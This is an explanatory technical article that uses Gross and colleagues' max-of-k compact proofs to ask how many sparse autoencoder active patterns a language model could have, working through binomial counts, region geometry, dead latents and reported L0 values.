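# Estimating how many feature combinations occur in a language model from sparse autoencoder sparsity and co-occurrence

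## Why the number of cases matters, and what an active pattern is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token that could come next. People usually estimate how well a model works by running it on a sample of texts. A mathematical proof would guarantee a bound on performance over a whole stated set of inputs, including untested ones. Researchers have written such proofs for very small networks. For large networks, the most obvious proof is too long because it consists of running the model on every input and recording the results.

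Mathematicians shorten proofs like this by sorting the inputs into cases and handling all the inputs in a case together. This only helps if there are far fewer cases than inputs, so anyone who proposes a way of sorting has to work out how many cases it produces. One way is to use sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that break down a model's internal state at each token into a short list of active units. Two inputs with the same list could perhaps go into the same case, so we need to estimate how many different lists occur in practice.

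### Proof by cases for a neural network

A precise version of the task comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They fix a probability distribution $D$ over inputs $t$ with correct answers $l$, and a score $f$ for the model's output $M(t)$. If the score is accuracy, $f$ is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. A theorem about the model then has the form

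$$\bar{s} = \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[f(l, M(t))] \ge b,$$

which puts a floor $b$ under the average score $\bar{s}$. The proof has two parts. One is a program that takes the model's weights and returns the number $b$. The other is an argument on paper that this number never exceeds the true average score, whatever the weights are. The argument is short compared with the weights of any serious network, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the cost of running the program, in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A compact proof is one that costs less to check than running the model on everything.

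To bring in cases, divide the inputs into groups $X_1, \dots, X_N$. Let $w_i$ be the probability that an input falls in group $X_i$, and find for each group a number $b_i$ that no input in it scores below. The average score is then at least the weighted sum of the group bounds:

$$\bar{s} \ge \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i b_i.$$

The cost is roughly $N$ times the cost of handling one case.

With accuracy as the score, each $b_i$ is 1 if the argument proves that the model gets every input in the group right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three groups have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the argument works for all but the last. The proved accuracy is 0.9, even if the model gets nearly all of the last group right. A case loses its entire weight if it contains even one input that the model gets wrong or that can't be proved right, so good cases need to be uniform as well as few.

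If every input is its own case, the bound is exact, but proving it takes the most compute because it requires running the model on every input. If all inputs form one case, a single argument has to cover the worst of them. This takes little compute, but it usually proves only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any model. Between these extremes, we can run the model on some of the inputs and count the rest as wrong. For a perfectly accurate model, running half of the inputs gives a bound of 50% for half the compute. Understanding the model helps only if it gives a higher bound than this method for the same compute.

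### The largest of k numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on the max-of-k task, where a model reads k whole numbers and must output the largest. Their models were transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with only one layer and one attention head (which lets one position in a sequence take in information from the others). They trained 151 of these models on sequences of four numbers, each one of the 64 integers from 0 to 63. On average, the models got 99.92% of all sequences right.

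Four positions with 64 options each make $64^4$ inputs, or about 16.8 million. In general, a vocabulary of size $v$ and a sequence of length $k$ make $v^k$ inputs. One run of the model takes on the order of $vkd$ operations, where $d$ is the length of the model's internal vectors (32 here), so the exhaustive proof takes on the order of $v^{k+1}kd$. Each extra number in the sequence multiplies this total by at least 64. The proof is still manageable for sequences of four, but for sequences of twenty, Gross and colleagues estimate that it would take about $2^{148}$ operations, some $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

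Then they looked at how the models do the task. The attention head gives more attention to larger numbers (raising a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4) and copies whatever it attends to. The first big saving needs only part of this explanation. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, Gross explained that it is enough to know that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and to count everything else as error.

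For the input (10, 25, 40, 7), the program checks simpler sequences instead of running the model on the input itself. These sequences also end in 7 and have 40 as their largest number, but each contains at most one other number, either 10 or 25. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model gets all of these right, it gets the original right too. Roughly, this is because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 10s and 25s can do no more harm than the worse of the two would alone.

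The program represents each simple sequence by three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. With a vocabulary of 64, there are at most $v^3$ = 262,144 combinations, however long the sequences are. For each combination, the program assumes the worst-case order and tries every possible count of the third number. The total computation is on the order of $v^3k^2$, so k is no longer an exponent. The table gives the results for this vocabulary, with accuracy averaged over 151 models for each k.

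| k | Inputs | Operations, exhaustive proof | Operations, cubic proof | Accuracy proved by the cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2^{24}$ | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| 5 | $2^{30}$ | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | 94.1% |
| 10 | $2^{60}$ | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | 91.4% |
| 20 | $2^{120}$ | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | 88.4% |

This greatly reduces the computation but weakens the guarantee. True accuracy stays above 99% in every row, so the gap between what the models do and what the proof guarantees grows from under 5 percentage points to about 11. Gross and colleagues also tried coarser splits, for which the computation grows at a rate closer to $v^2$ than to $v^3$. For sequences of four, their best bound of this kind was about 70%, and some variants guaranteed practically nothing. The weights contain many small leftover terms that do no harm in practice, but a worst-case bound has to hold even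 if they all combine in the most damaging way. The more inputs a case groups together, the more potential damage the bound has to allow for.

### Where the cases would come from in a language model

The cubic proof depends on someone having worked out what the network does. Nobody has a comparably complete account of a large language model, so its cases would have to come from another source, preferably an automatic procedure.

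Gross's candidate was case analysis. When Filan asked why these proofs adapt so easily to different weightings of the inputs, Gross answered that "the first thing you do in a proof is you do case analysis", after which you can choose the weights freely. In max-of-k, the cases depend on which token is the largest. Gross said that in proofs that use a crosscoder (a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers of the model at once), each feature in some sense corresponds to a case, and that the same is true of ordinary sparse autoencoders. Filan then wondered whether case analysis works because a network doesn't treat every input differently, which would leave "way fewer cases to think about than you have inputs". Gross broadly agreed that this is why networks generalise and why the proofs can be shortened, to the extent that either is possible.

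This is a persuasive argument that there should be fewer cases than inputs, but it doesn't establish how many fewer, and neither of them offered a number. Gross was also talking about single features, whereas a token in a real model usually activates dozens of them together. Splitting inputs by single features gives at most one case per feature, while splitting them by whole sets of features could give vastly more cases, each much more specific. Crosscoder proofs split by single features, which takes less computation, and so far the bounds they give for a full model are vacuous, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026).

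Both benefit because Gross counts only the time it takes to check a proof, not the time it takes to find it. So the count excludes the large amount of compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model computes a vector of $n$ numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) described features as properties of the input that the model represents as directions in the space of these vectors. They also showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, as long as few features are active at once, and called this superposition. If large models do the same, a tool for reading off the features needs more than $n$ units.

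A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is such a tool. It has one hidden layer, and its training goal is to reconstruct the activation from a few active hidden units. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the description of a large set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 3 models, an activation $x$ goes through two steps:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

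The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ turn the $n$ numbers of $x$ into $m$ scores, with $m$ much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ then turn the non-zero scores into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation. Training penalises both the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the number of non-zero scores.

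Each of the $m$ hidden units is a *latent*, and $m$ is the *width* of the SAE. McDougall and colleagues prefer the word "latent" because it distinguishes what the SAE has learned from the features that the model itself may be using, which may differ. A latent is *active* on a token when its entry in $f(x)$ is above zero. *L0* is the number of active latents, averaged over tokens. In formulas, L0 is often written as $k$, which is unrelated to the k in max-of-k. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have widths from about 16,000 to about a million and were trained with target L0 values between 10 and 150. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used targets of 80 and 160 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, at widths of 16,000 and 65,000.

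L0 is an average, and how much the counts for individual tokens differ from it depends on $\sigma$. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest scores, so every token has the same number of active latents. Both of these releases instead use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold and sets any score below it to zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

The *density* of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense when this fraction is above 0.1.

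The *active pattern* of a token at a given layer is the set of latents that are active there:

$$S(x) = \{\, i : f(x)_i > 0 \,\}.$$

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, call the same set a signature. A signature does not include how strongly each latent fires.

This made-up example uses an SAE of width six and the four tokens of "Rome is in Italy". The numbers are the entries of $f(x)$ at one layer.

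| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latent 6 | Active pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | {1, 2, 4} |
| is | 0.4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | {1, 3} |
| in | 0.7 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | {1, 3} |
| Italy | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | {2, 5} |
| *Density* | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | |

The tokens have three, two, two and two active latents, so L0 is 9/4, or 2.25, a value that no single token has. The densities also add up to 2.25. This is no accident: L0 and the sum of the densities both count the non-zero entries in the table and divide by the number of tokens, so they agree for every SAE on every text. Latents 1 and 3 are active together on two tokens, which makes them an example of *co-occurrence*. (With only four tokens, any latent that fires at all has a density above 0.1, so the label "dense" means something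 only on a large sample.)

"Is" and "in" have the same active pattern, although latent 3 fires almost twice as strongly on "is". In any proof that treats them as one case, the same argument has to hold for both strengths and every strength in between.

### One token or a whole text

An active pattern belongs to one token at one layer. If a model has $L$ layers with an SAE at every layer, an input text of $T$ tokens has $T \times L$ active patterns.

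A case that is meant to determine what the model does with a text has to include information about the earlier tokens as well as the last one. The model predicts the next token from the last token's position, but later layers can still draw information from the earlier tokens. Two texts with the same pattern at the last token in some middle layer may therefore lead to different predictions.

Bolik and colleagues combine the patterns of a text by taking their union, which for "Rome is in Italy" is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The union is useful for measuring how similar two texts are, but it leaves out too much for a proof. We can't tell from it which latent fired on which token, and "Italy is in Rome" could easily have the same union. We could instead keep the patterns in order, as the list {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3}, {1, 3}, {2, 5}. If each token can have any one of $P$ patterns, there are up to $P^T$ lists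 for a text of $T$ tokens, so even the three patterns in the example allow $3^4 = 81$ lists of length four. The exhaustive proof for max-of-k takes so much computation because its number of cases grows in the same way, with vocabulary items in place of patterns. So there can be many cases for whole texts even when each token has few possible patterns. A crosscoder uses a single set of latents for all its layers, which gives each token one pattern instead of $L$, but the number of cases still grows in this way with the length of the text.

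### Three counts

The *possible patterns* are all the sets of latents that the width and L0 of an SAE allow. In the example, six latents with two or three active at a time allow 15 + 20 = 35 sets. The *realised patterns* are the distinct patterns that inputs produce. The example has three. We have to compare that count with the number of *inputs*, which is four if each token counts as one input.

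Each token produces only one pattern at a given layer, so there can't be more realised patterns than inputs. There also can't be more than the number of possible patterns, which anyone can calculate without running the model. If there were fewer possible patterns than inputs, some inputs would have to share a pattern. If there are more, inputs may or may not share patterns, and we can find out only from data on which latents fire and which fire together.

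For a proof, the realised patterns must be far enough below the inputs in number to make up for the extra work each case takes compared with one run of the model. Rare patterns matter less than the raw count suggests, because a proof can leave them out and lose only their share of the inputs' total weight. A count based on entropy, which measures how evenly the inputs spread over the patterns, is therefore also useful.

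The number of inputs depends on what the theorem is about. If it is about a fixed dataset, the inputs are the texts in that dataset, and running the model on all of them takes a lot of compute but is possible. If it is about every text of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $v$, there are $v^T$ inputs, which is about $10^{94}$ for twenty-token texts and a vocabulary of 50,000. Researchers can count the realised patterns in a dataset directly and compare that count with the number of inputs in the same dataset, but they have to extrapolate to make any comparison with $10^{94}$ inputs.

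## How many patterns are possible

The maximum number of patterns depends on the SAE's width $m$ and how many latents can be active at once.

### Counting the sets

If any set of latents could be active, there would be $2^m$ possible sets, because each latent is either on or off. For a width of $m = 16{,}384$, that is about $10^{4932}$.

An SAE keeps nearly all of its latents off, so this ceiling is much too high. If exactly $k$ latents are active, the number of sets is the binomial coefficient

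$$\binom{m}{k} = \frac{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)}{k!}.$$

The numerator counts the ordered ways to pick $k$ latents, and dividing by $k!$ leaves each set counted once. If up to $k$ latents may be active, the ceiling is the sum of the binomial coefficients for every number from 0 to $k$. At a width of 16,384, there are 255 times as many sets of 64 latents as sets of 63, so for $k = 64$ the sum is only 0.4% larger than its last term.

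Numbers of this size are easier to compare in bits, where each bit is a factor of two. When $k$ is much smaller than $m$, a good approximation is

$$\log_2\binom{m}{k} \approx k\log_2\frac{m}{k} + k\log_2 e - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi k).$$

If $m$ = 16,384 and $k$ = 64, then $m/k$ is 256 and the first term is 64 × 8 = 512. Adding the second term, 92.3, and subtracting the third, 4.3, gives 600.0 bits. A direct calculation gives nearly the same result. If all 64 factors in the numerator were 16,384, their product would be $2^{896}$. They fall from 16,384 to 16,321, which lowers the exponent by 0.2. The denominator, 64!, is about $1.27 \times 10^{89}$, or $2^{296.0}$. Dividing by it leaves $2^{599.8}$, or about $3.7 \times 10^{180}$ possible patterns.

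The table gives the same calculation for other values of $k$, and for a width of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$).

| Active latents $k$ | Bits at width 16,384 | Bits added by one more latent, width 16,384 | Bits at width 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 118 | 10.5 | 178 |
| 50 | 486 | 8.3 | 786 |
| 64 | 600 | 8.0 | 984 |
| 100 | 875 | 7.3 | 1,475 |
| 150 | 1,226 | 6.7 | 2,127 |
| 200 | 1,553 | 6.3 | 2,755 |

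The maximum number of patterns is very sensitive to $k$. Near $k$ = 64, each extra active latent multiplies it by about 250. The SAE's width matters less. Doubling the width adds about one bit per active latent, so at $k$ = 64 it raises the maximum about as much as adding eight active latents.

This sensitivity matters for SAEs in which the number of active latents varies from token to token. An SAE with an L0 of 64 may have 200 active latents on some tokens, so the ceiling must include sets of 200. $2^{600}$ is therefore a strict limit for a TopK SAE with $k$ = 64, but it only describes a typical token for a JumpReLU SAE with the same L0.

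Either way, so many patterns are possible that inputs need not share them. If at most two latents could be active, only about 134 million patterns would be possible, so a corpus of ten billion tokens would have to repeat some. Allowing three raises the number to about 730 billion, enough in principle for every token to have its own.

### The geometric limit

So far we have assumed that each latent can be on or off independently of the others. In a real SAE, the latents are all computed from the same activation, a vector of $n$ numbers, and $n$ is much smaller than $m$, so some combinations cannot occur.

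In an SAE with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, latent $i$ is active when $w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0$, where $x$ is the activation, $w_i$ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ is its bias. The points where this score is zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The latent is active on one side and inactive on the other. JumpReLU replaces zero with a positive threshold, which only shifts the hyperplane. The active pattern therefore shows which side of each of the $m$ hyperplanes the activation is on.

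The hyperplanes divide the space of activations into regions, one for each pattern that can occur. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) proves that these regions cover the space without overlapping, and that within each region the SAE is an affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) adds that each region is convex, so if two activations have the same pattern, every point on the straight line between them has it too.

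Three lines in a plane show how geometry limits the count. Three switches have eight settings, but three lines make at most seven regions, so at least one setting can't occur. For $m$ hyperplanes in $n$ dimensions, the maximum is

$$R(m,n) = \sum_{j=0}^{n}\binom{m}{j},$$

a result that Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, take from Zaslavsky's work of 1975. This is the same sum as for "up to $k$ active latents", with $n$ in place of $k$. The geometry of an $n$-dimensional space thus allows exactly as many patterns as a rule that at most $n$ latents may be active.

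Activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B model have 2,304 entries. With 16,384 latents, the formula gives about $2^{9592}$ regions. That is a tiny fraction of the $2^{16384}$ unrestricted sets but far more than the $2^{600}$ sets possible at $k$ = 64, so the geometric limit doesn't restrict the count at that sparsity. It would do so only if the activations lay in a flat slice of fewer than 64 dimensions.

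TopK SAEs need a separate argument because whether a latent is active depends on the scores of the other latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that the region where a TopK latent is active can consist of several separate pieces, whereas for ReLU it is always a single half-space. Budd and colleagues describe the regions of a TopK SAE as the cells of a power diagram (a map that assigns each point to its nearest centre, after adjusting the squared distance to each centre by a fixed amount). Each set of $k$ latents has one cell, so the upper limit is again $\binom{m}{k}$, though some cells may be empty.

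### Whether every sparse pattern has a region

There are far more regions ($2^{9592}$) than sparse patterns ($2^{600}$), but the regions may not include all the sparse patterns, because most of them could belong to patterns with thousands of active latents.

Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) answered this for classifiers that attach several labels to a document, in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*. These classifiers have one hyperplane per label, so asking which labels can occur together is equivalent to asking which latents can fire together. They proved that $2k+1$ dimensions are enough to arrange the hyperplanes so that every set of up to $k$ labels has a region. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, cite a matching lower bound, by which fewer dimensions are not enough when there are at least $3k+1$ labels. For $k = 64$, the required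 number is 129 dimensions, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304.

Some of these regions could be so thin that no real activation would land in them. Bangachev and colleagues measure this by the margin, the distance by which every score clears its threshold when all vectors have length one. The largest margin that any arrangement can give to all sets of $k$ is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, or 1/16 for $k$ = 64. They proved that a margin of this order requires a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$. For the worked example, $k\ln(m/k)$ is about 355. The theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, but 2,304 dimensions would be enough for any constant up to about 6. Geometry alone therefore probably doesn't lower the ceiling of $10^{180}$.

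That result holds for the best possible arrangement, which training may not find. Grivas and colleagues trained a classifier with 50 dimensions and 8,921 labels on clinical records. It could not produce one set of seven labels that a test document had, although 15 dimensions would be enough for a layer built for the purpose. A trained SAE probably cannot produce some sets of latents either. Solving a linear programme (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) shows whether a given set is possible, but nobody can do this for $10^{180}$ sets.

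### How many features a model could store

Researchers choose the width of an SAE, and the model may have more features than the SAE does. If so, a wider SAE might pick up more of them, which would raise the upper limit on the number of possible patterns.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions a layer needs to hold $m$ features when at most $k$ are active at a time. Each active feature adds its own direction to the activation, scaled by its strength. If the features can be read back by any method, classical results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. If each feature has to be readable by its own linear probe, Garg and colleagues prove that about $k^2\log m$ dimensions suffice and that nearly as many are necessary.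 Linear probes need more dimensions because every other active feature slightly disturbs the reading, and up to $k$ of these disturbances can add up.

In both cases $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The required number of dimensions grows much faster with the number of features active at once, especially when the features are read linearly. An SAE's encoder reads linearly before it applies its threshold, and Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a threshold doesn't help much. But their lower bound is uninformative for the worked example, because for $k$ = 64 and $m$ = 16,384 its conditions hold only for reading errors larger than the feature values.

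This problem is harder than the one about labels, which only required that some activation produce each pattern. Here, when the model builds an activation from 64 features, the SAE has to recover those same 64. An SAE could therefore have a region for every sparse pattern and still activate the wrong latents for many combinations of features.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data, places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It estimates that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need about a billion features to be equally crowded. Nobody knows whether real models store that many. If one did, and an SAE had a latent for each, up to about $2^{1617}$ patterns would be possible at $k$ = 64.

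### The precedent of ordinary neurons

Long before there were SAEs for language models, researchers asked how many on-off patterns are possible in a network of ReLU neurons, which switch on and off as SAE features do. The maximum number grows exponentially with the number of layers, and many took this to explain why deep networks work well. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) looked instead at how many patterns a typical network has.

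Their theorem covers networks with random weights and biases. It requires that no neuron's output changes too steeply with the input and that the biases don't cluster too tightly around particular values. If the network has $N$ neurons and $n$ inputs, with $N \ge n$, the average number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most

$$\frac{(TN)^n}{n!},$$

where $T$ is a constant that depends on the two conditions. The number of layers appears nowhere else in the bound. To create many patterns, a neuron has to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves, so its score must swing back and forth across its threshold. That takes either very steep or very well-coordinated weights, and neither random initialisation nor ordinary training tends to produce them.

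Hanin and Rolnick tested this by training networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, a task that favours having many regions. Ninety-six neurons have $2^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, on-off settings. The theory predicts $96^2/2$ = 4,608 regions, and the networks started close to that number. Training increased the number of regions by at most a small factor, with larger increases when there was more to memorise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, they counted regions along straight lines through the input space and found roughly 96 per line, one for each neuron.

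These numbers are small because a plane has two dimensions and a line has one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, more than the network has neurons, and for that case the theorem's bound is $2^{96}$. For an SAE, which has a single layer of hyperplanes, the result adds nothing to the count of $2^{9592}$ regions above. But it suggests that if the activations that text produces stay close to a low-dimensional surface, they will cross far fewer regions than the whole space contains.

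Later work extends the theory to components of language models. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, study attention in the limit where each head attends only to its highest-scoring token. With $H$ heads, $L$ layers and $N$ tokens, the maximum number of regions grows as $N^{HL}$, as long as there are fewer heads than dimensions. Su and colleagues study mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to $k$ of $N$ sub-networks. They prove that the maximum number of regions is proportional to $\binom{N}{k}$, the same binomial as for SAEs. They also find that when the data have few dimensions, mixtures of experts keep many of their regions, while dense networks lose most of theirs.

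These figures are all maxima, and measurements in language models are much narrower in scope. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) recorded on-off patterns over 500,000 tokens, but only for eight selected neurons in one layer, which allow 256 patterns. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) looked for regions in which small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. These seem to be much larger than the regions that each correspond to a single neuron on-off pattern, which would mean that many patterns are equivalent in practice. However, the evidence is indirect, Gemma models didn't fit the trend, and the study didn't estimate the number of stable regions.

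### Dead latents

Some latents never fire. These dead latents add no patterns, so $m$ in the formulas should be the number of latents that fire, not the full width. If a share $\delta$ of the latents is dead, the ceiling falls by about $k\log_2\frac{1}{1-\delta}$ bits.

Early large SAEs had many dead latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note that an SAE with 34 million latents trained by Templeton and colleagues had only 12 million living ones. In Gao and colleagues' own experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a training loss that has the dead latents reconstruct whatever the living ones miss.

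In the worked example, the ceiling would fall by 7 bits if 7% of the latents were dead, by 96 bits if the dead share were the same as in Templeton's SAE, and by about 214 bits if 90% were dead. Even with 90% dead, $2^{386}$ patterns would remain possible. Having eight fewer active latents would lower the ceiling more than if a third of the latents were dead.

More recent figures for the share of dead latents in language models are close to zero. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. With the same settings, over 70% of latents were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They trace the difference to the average activation. In some models, this average is large compared with the variation between tokens, so a latent that points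 away from it starts with a negative score on every input and never fires. Subtracting the average before training solved the problem in nearly all models.

In the extreme case of their analysis, the average dominates completely, so the same $k$ latents of an untrained TopK SAE are active on every input and all the others are dead. The SAE then has exactly one pattern, although the formula for the full width still gives an enormous upper bound.

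Some SAEs still have dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on Gemini's text embeddings (one vector per text). With 64 latents active per text, 29% of the latents were dead, and with 256 active, 4% were dead. The extra loss from Gao and colleagues reduced the 29% to 0.4%.

All these figures depend on how many tokens a latent can go without firing before researchers count it as dead. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, so a latent that responds to something that occurs less than once in 10 million tokens may count as dead and still fire in a larger corpus. An upper bound for every possible text would have to include such latents, unless there were also a proof that they can never fire.

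## How many latents are active per token

The number of possible patterns depends more on how many latents are active per token (L0) than on the SAE's width, so any estimate needs a good figure for L0. L0 is easy to measure for a given SAE, but the people who train the SAE largely decide its value, and researchers disagree about whether there is a right one.

### Measuring and setting L0

L0 is an average, so measuring it requires a sample of text. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in all. They left out the special tokens that mark the start or end of a text or pad it to a fixed length.

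In a TopK SAE, the trainer sets L0 directly by choosing $k$. Alibaba's Qwen team set $k$ to 50 or 100 in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of TopK SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The measured average L0 can be slightly lower than $k$. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs with $k$ = 64 and measured averages between 63.3 and 64, probably because fewer than 64 latents had positive scores on some tokens.

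During training, BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token at $k$. It pools the scores of a batch of $b$ tokens and keeps the $b \times k$ highest, so one token can have more than $k$ active latents and another fewer. After training, a single fixed threshold determines which latents are active, so the average can differ from $k$. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen3-8B that differ only in their training data. SAEs trained on randomly selected data had an L0 (average number of active latents per token) of about 86, regardless of how much data was selected. SAEs trained on data selected another way had an L0 between 63 and 70.

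Older SAEs use plain ReLU with an L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths of all active latents and multiplies the sum by a coefficient $\lambda$. The trainer chooses $\lambda$ and measures L0 afterwards. L0 can be very sensitive to $\lambda$. When Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders with 8,192 latents this way, L0 was 2,708 for $\lambda$ = 0.001, 620 for 0.003 and 63 for 0.01.

JumpReLU SAEs can penalise the number of active latents directly. McDougall and colleagues use a penalty that is smallest at a target value $L_0^\star$:

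$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\bigl(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\bigr)^2,$$

where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. The penalty rises on both sides of the target, so it discourages having too few active latents as well as too many. In this form, it compares each token's own count with the target, which should also make the counts of different tokens more alike. If training averaged the counts over a batch first, only the average would have to stay near the target.

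### Reported values

Most recent releases have an L0 between 10 and 160, but a few studies go higher. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses TopK SAEs with $k$ = 192 for two small Qwen3 models. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) increases the target L0 with the width of the SAE, from 20 to about 650.

| SAEs | Language models | Type | Width | L0 |
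|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | TopK | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3 | JumpReLU | 16K, 65K | 80 or 160 (targets) |
| *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026 | Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 64K | 63 to 87 at one setting, 128 to 170 at another |
| *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, 2026 | Qwen3-4B | TopK | 27K | 192 |
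| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU | 16K to 1M | 10, 50, 100 or 150 (targets) |
| *Resurrecting the Salmon*, 2025 | Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU | 16K to 1M | 20 to 650 (targets) |
| *Older:* Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | JumpReLU | 16K to 128K | 35 to 127 |
| *Older:* Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK variant | 32K, 128K | 29 to 35 |
| *Older:* OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, 2024 | GPT-2 | TopK | 32K, 128K | 32 |

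The figures for the three older releases are measurements by Delisle and Tan on a selection of the SAEs in each.

People who use these SAEs often choose L0 values near the low end. In *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the model card for one part of Gemma Scope 2, Google generally recommends an L0 of 30 to 60. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits automatic descriptions of latents, deliberately using standard tools. Its main analysis uses Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with an L0 between 10 and 20.

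### What the average leaves out

L0 depends on the text. Delisle and Tan measured the L0 of 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia articles and compared it with the L0 given in each SAE's label. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the measured values were within about 3% of the labels. For layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, they were 13% to 18% higher. For example, an SAE labelled 75 had an average of 88.8 active latents per token. An estimate of the number of patterns in a corpus should therefore use an L0 measured on that corpus.

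The number of active latents per token (L0) also varies between layers. *HalluSAE* (2026) lists L0 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,072 latents, one for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. It is 30 in the first layer, 42 in the tenth, and about 31 on average in the layers numbered 23 to 35. Google released several SAEs with different L0 values for each layer, so these differences partly reflect which SAEs the study used and don't show that the model has more active features in the tenth layer.

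In many models, the activation at the first position in a text is far larger than at any other, and an SAE may need separate latents for it. In an SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on Llama 3.1 8B with $k$ = 64, 62 latents fired almost exclusively on the token that marks the start of the text. These latents add almost nothing to the number of patterns, because the start marker always produces the same one. The model can't use later tokens when it processes the first position, so the marker's activation there never changes.

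If a model has no start marker, the first token is an ordinary word and its pattern can vary. The Qwen team trained its SAEs without activations of extreme size, which occur mostly at the first token. When Delisle and Tan tested one of these SAEs on layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, about 0.8% of the activations were outliers, or roughly one per 128-token passage. The SAE left 24% of the variance unexplained when they excluded the outliers, but when they included them, its total error was slightly larger than if it had always predicted the average activation. A TopK SAE still activates 50 latents on such a token, so counting active latents doesn't reveal that the reconstruction has failed.

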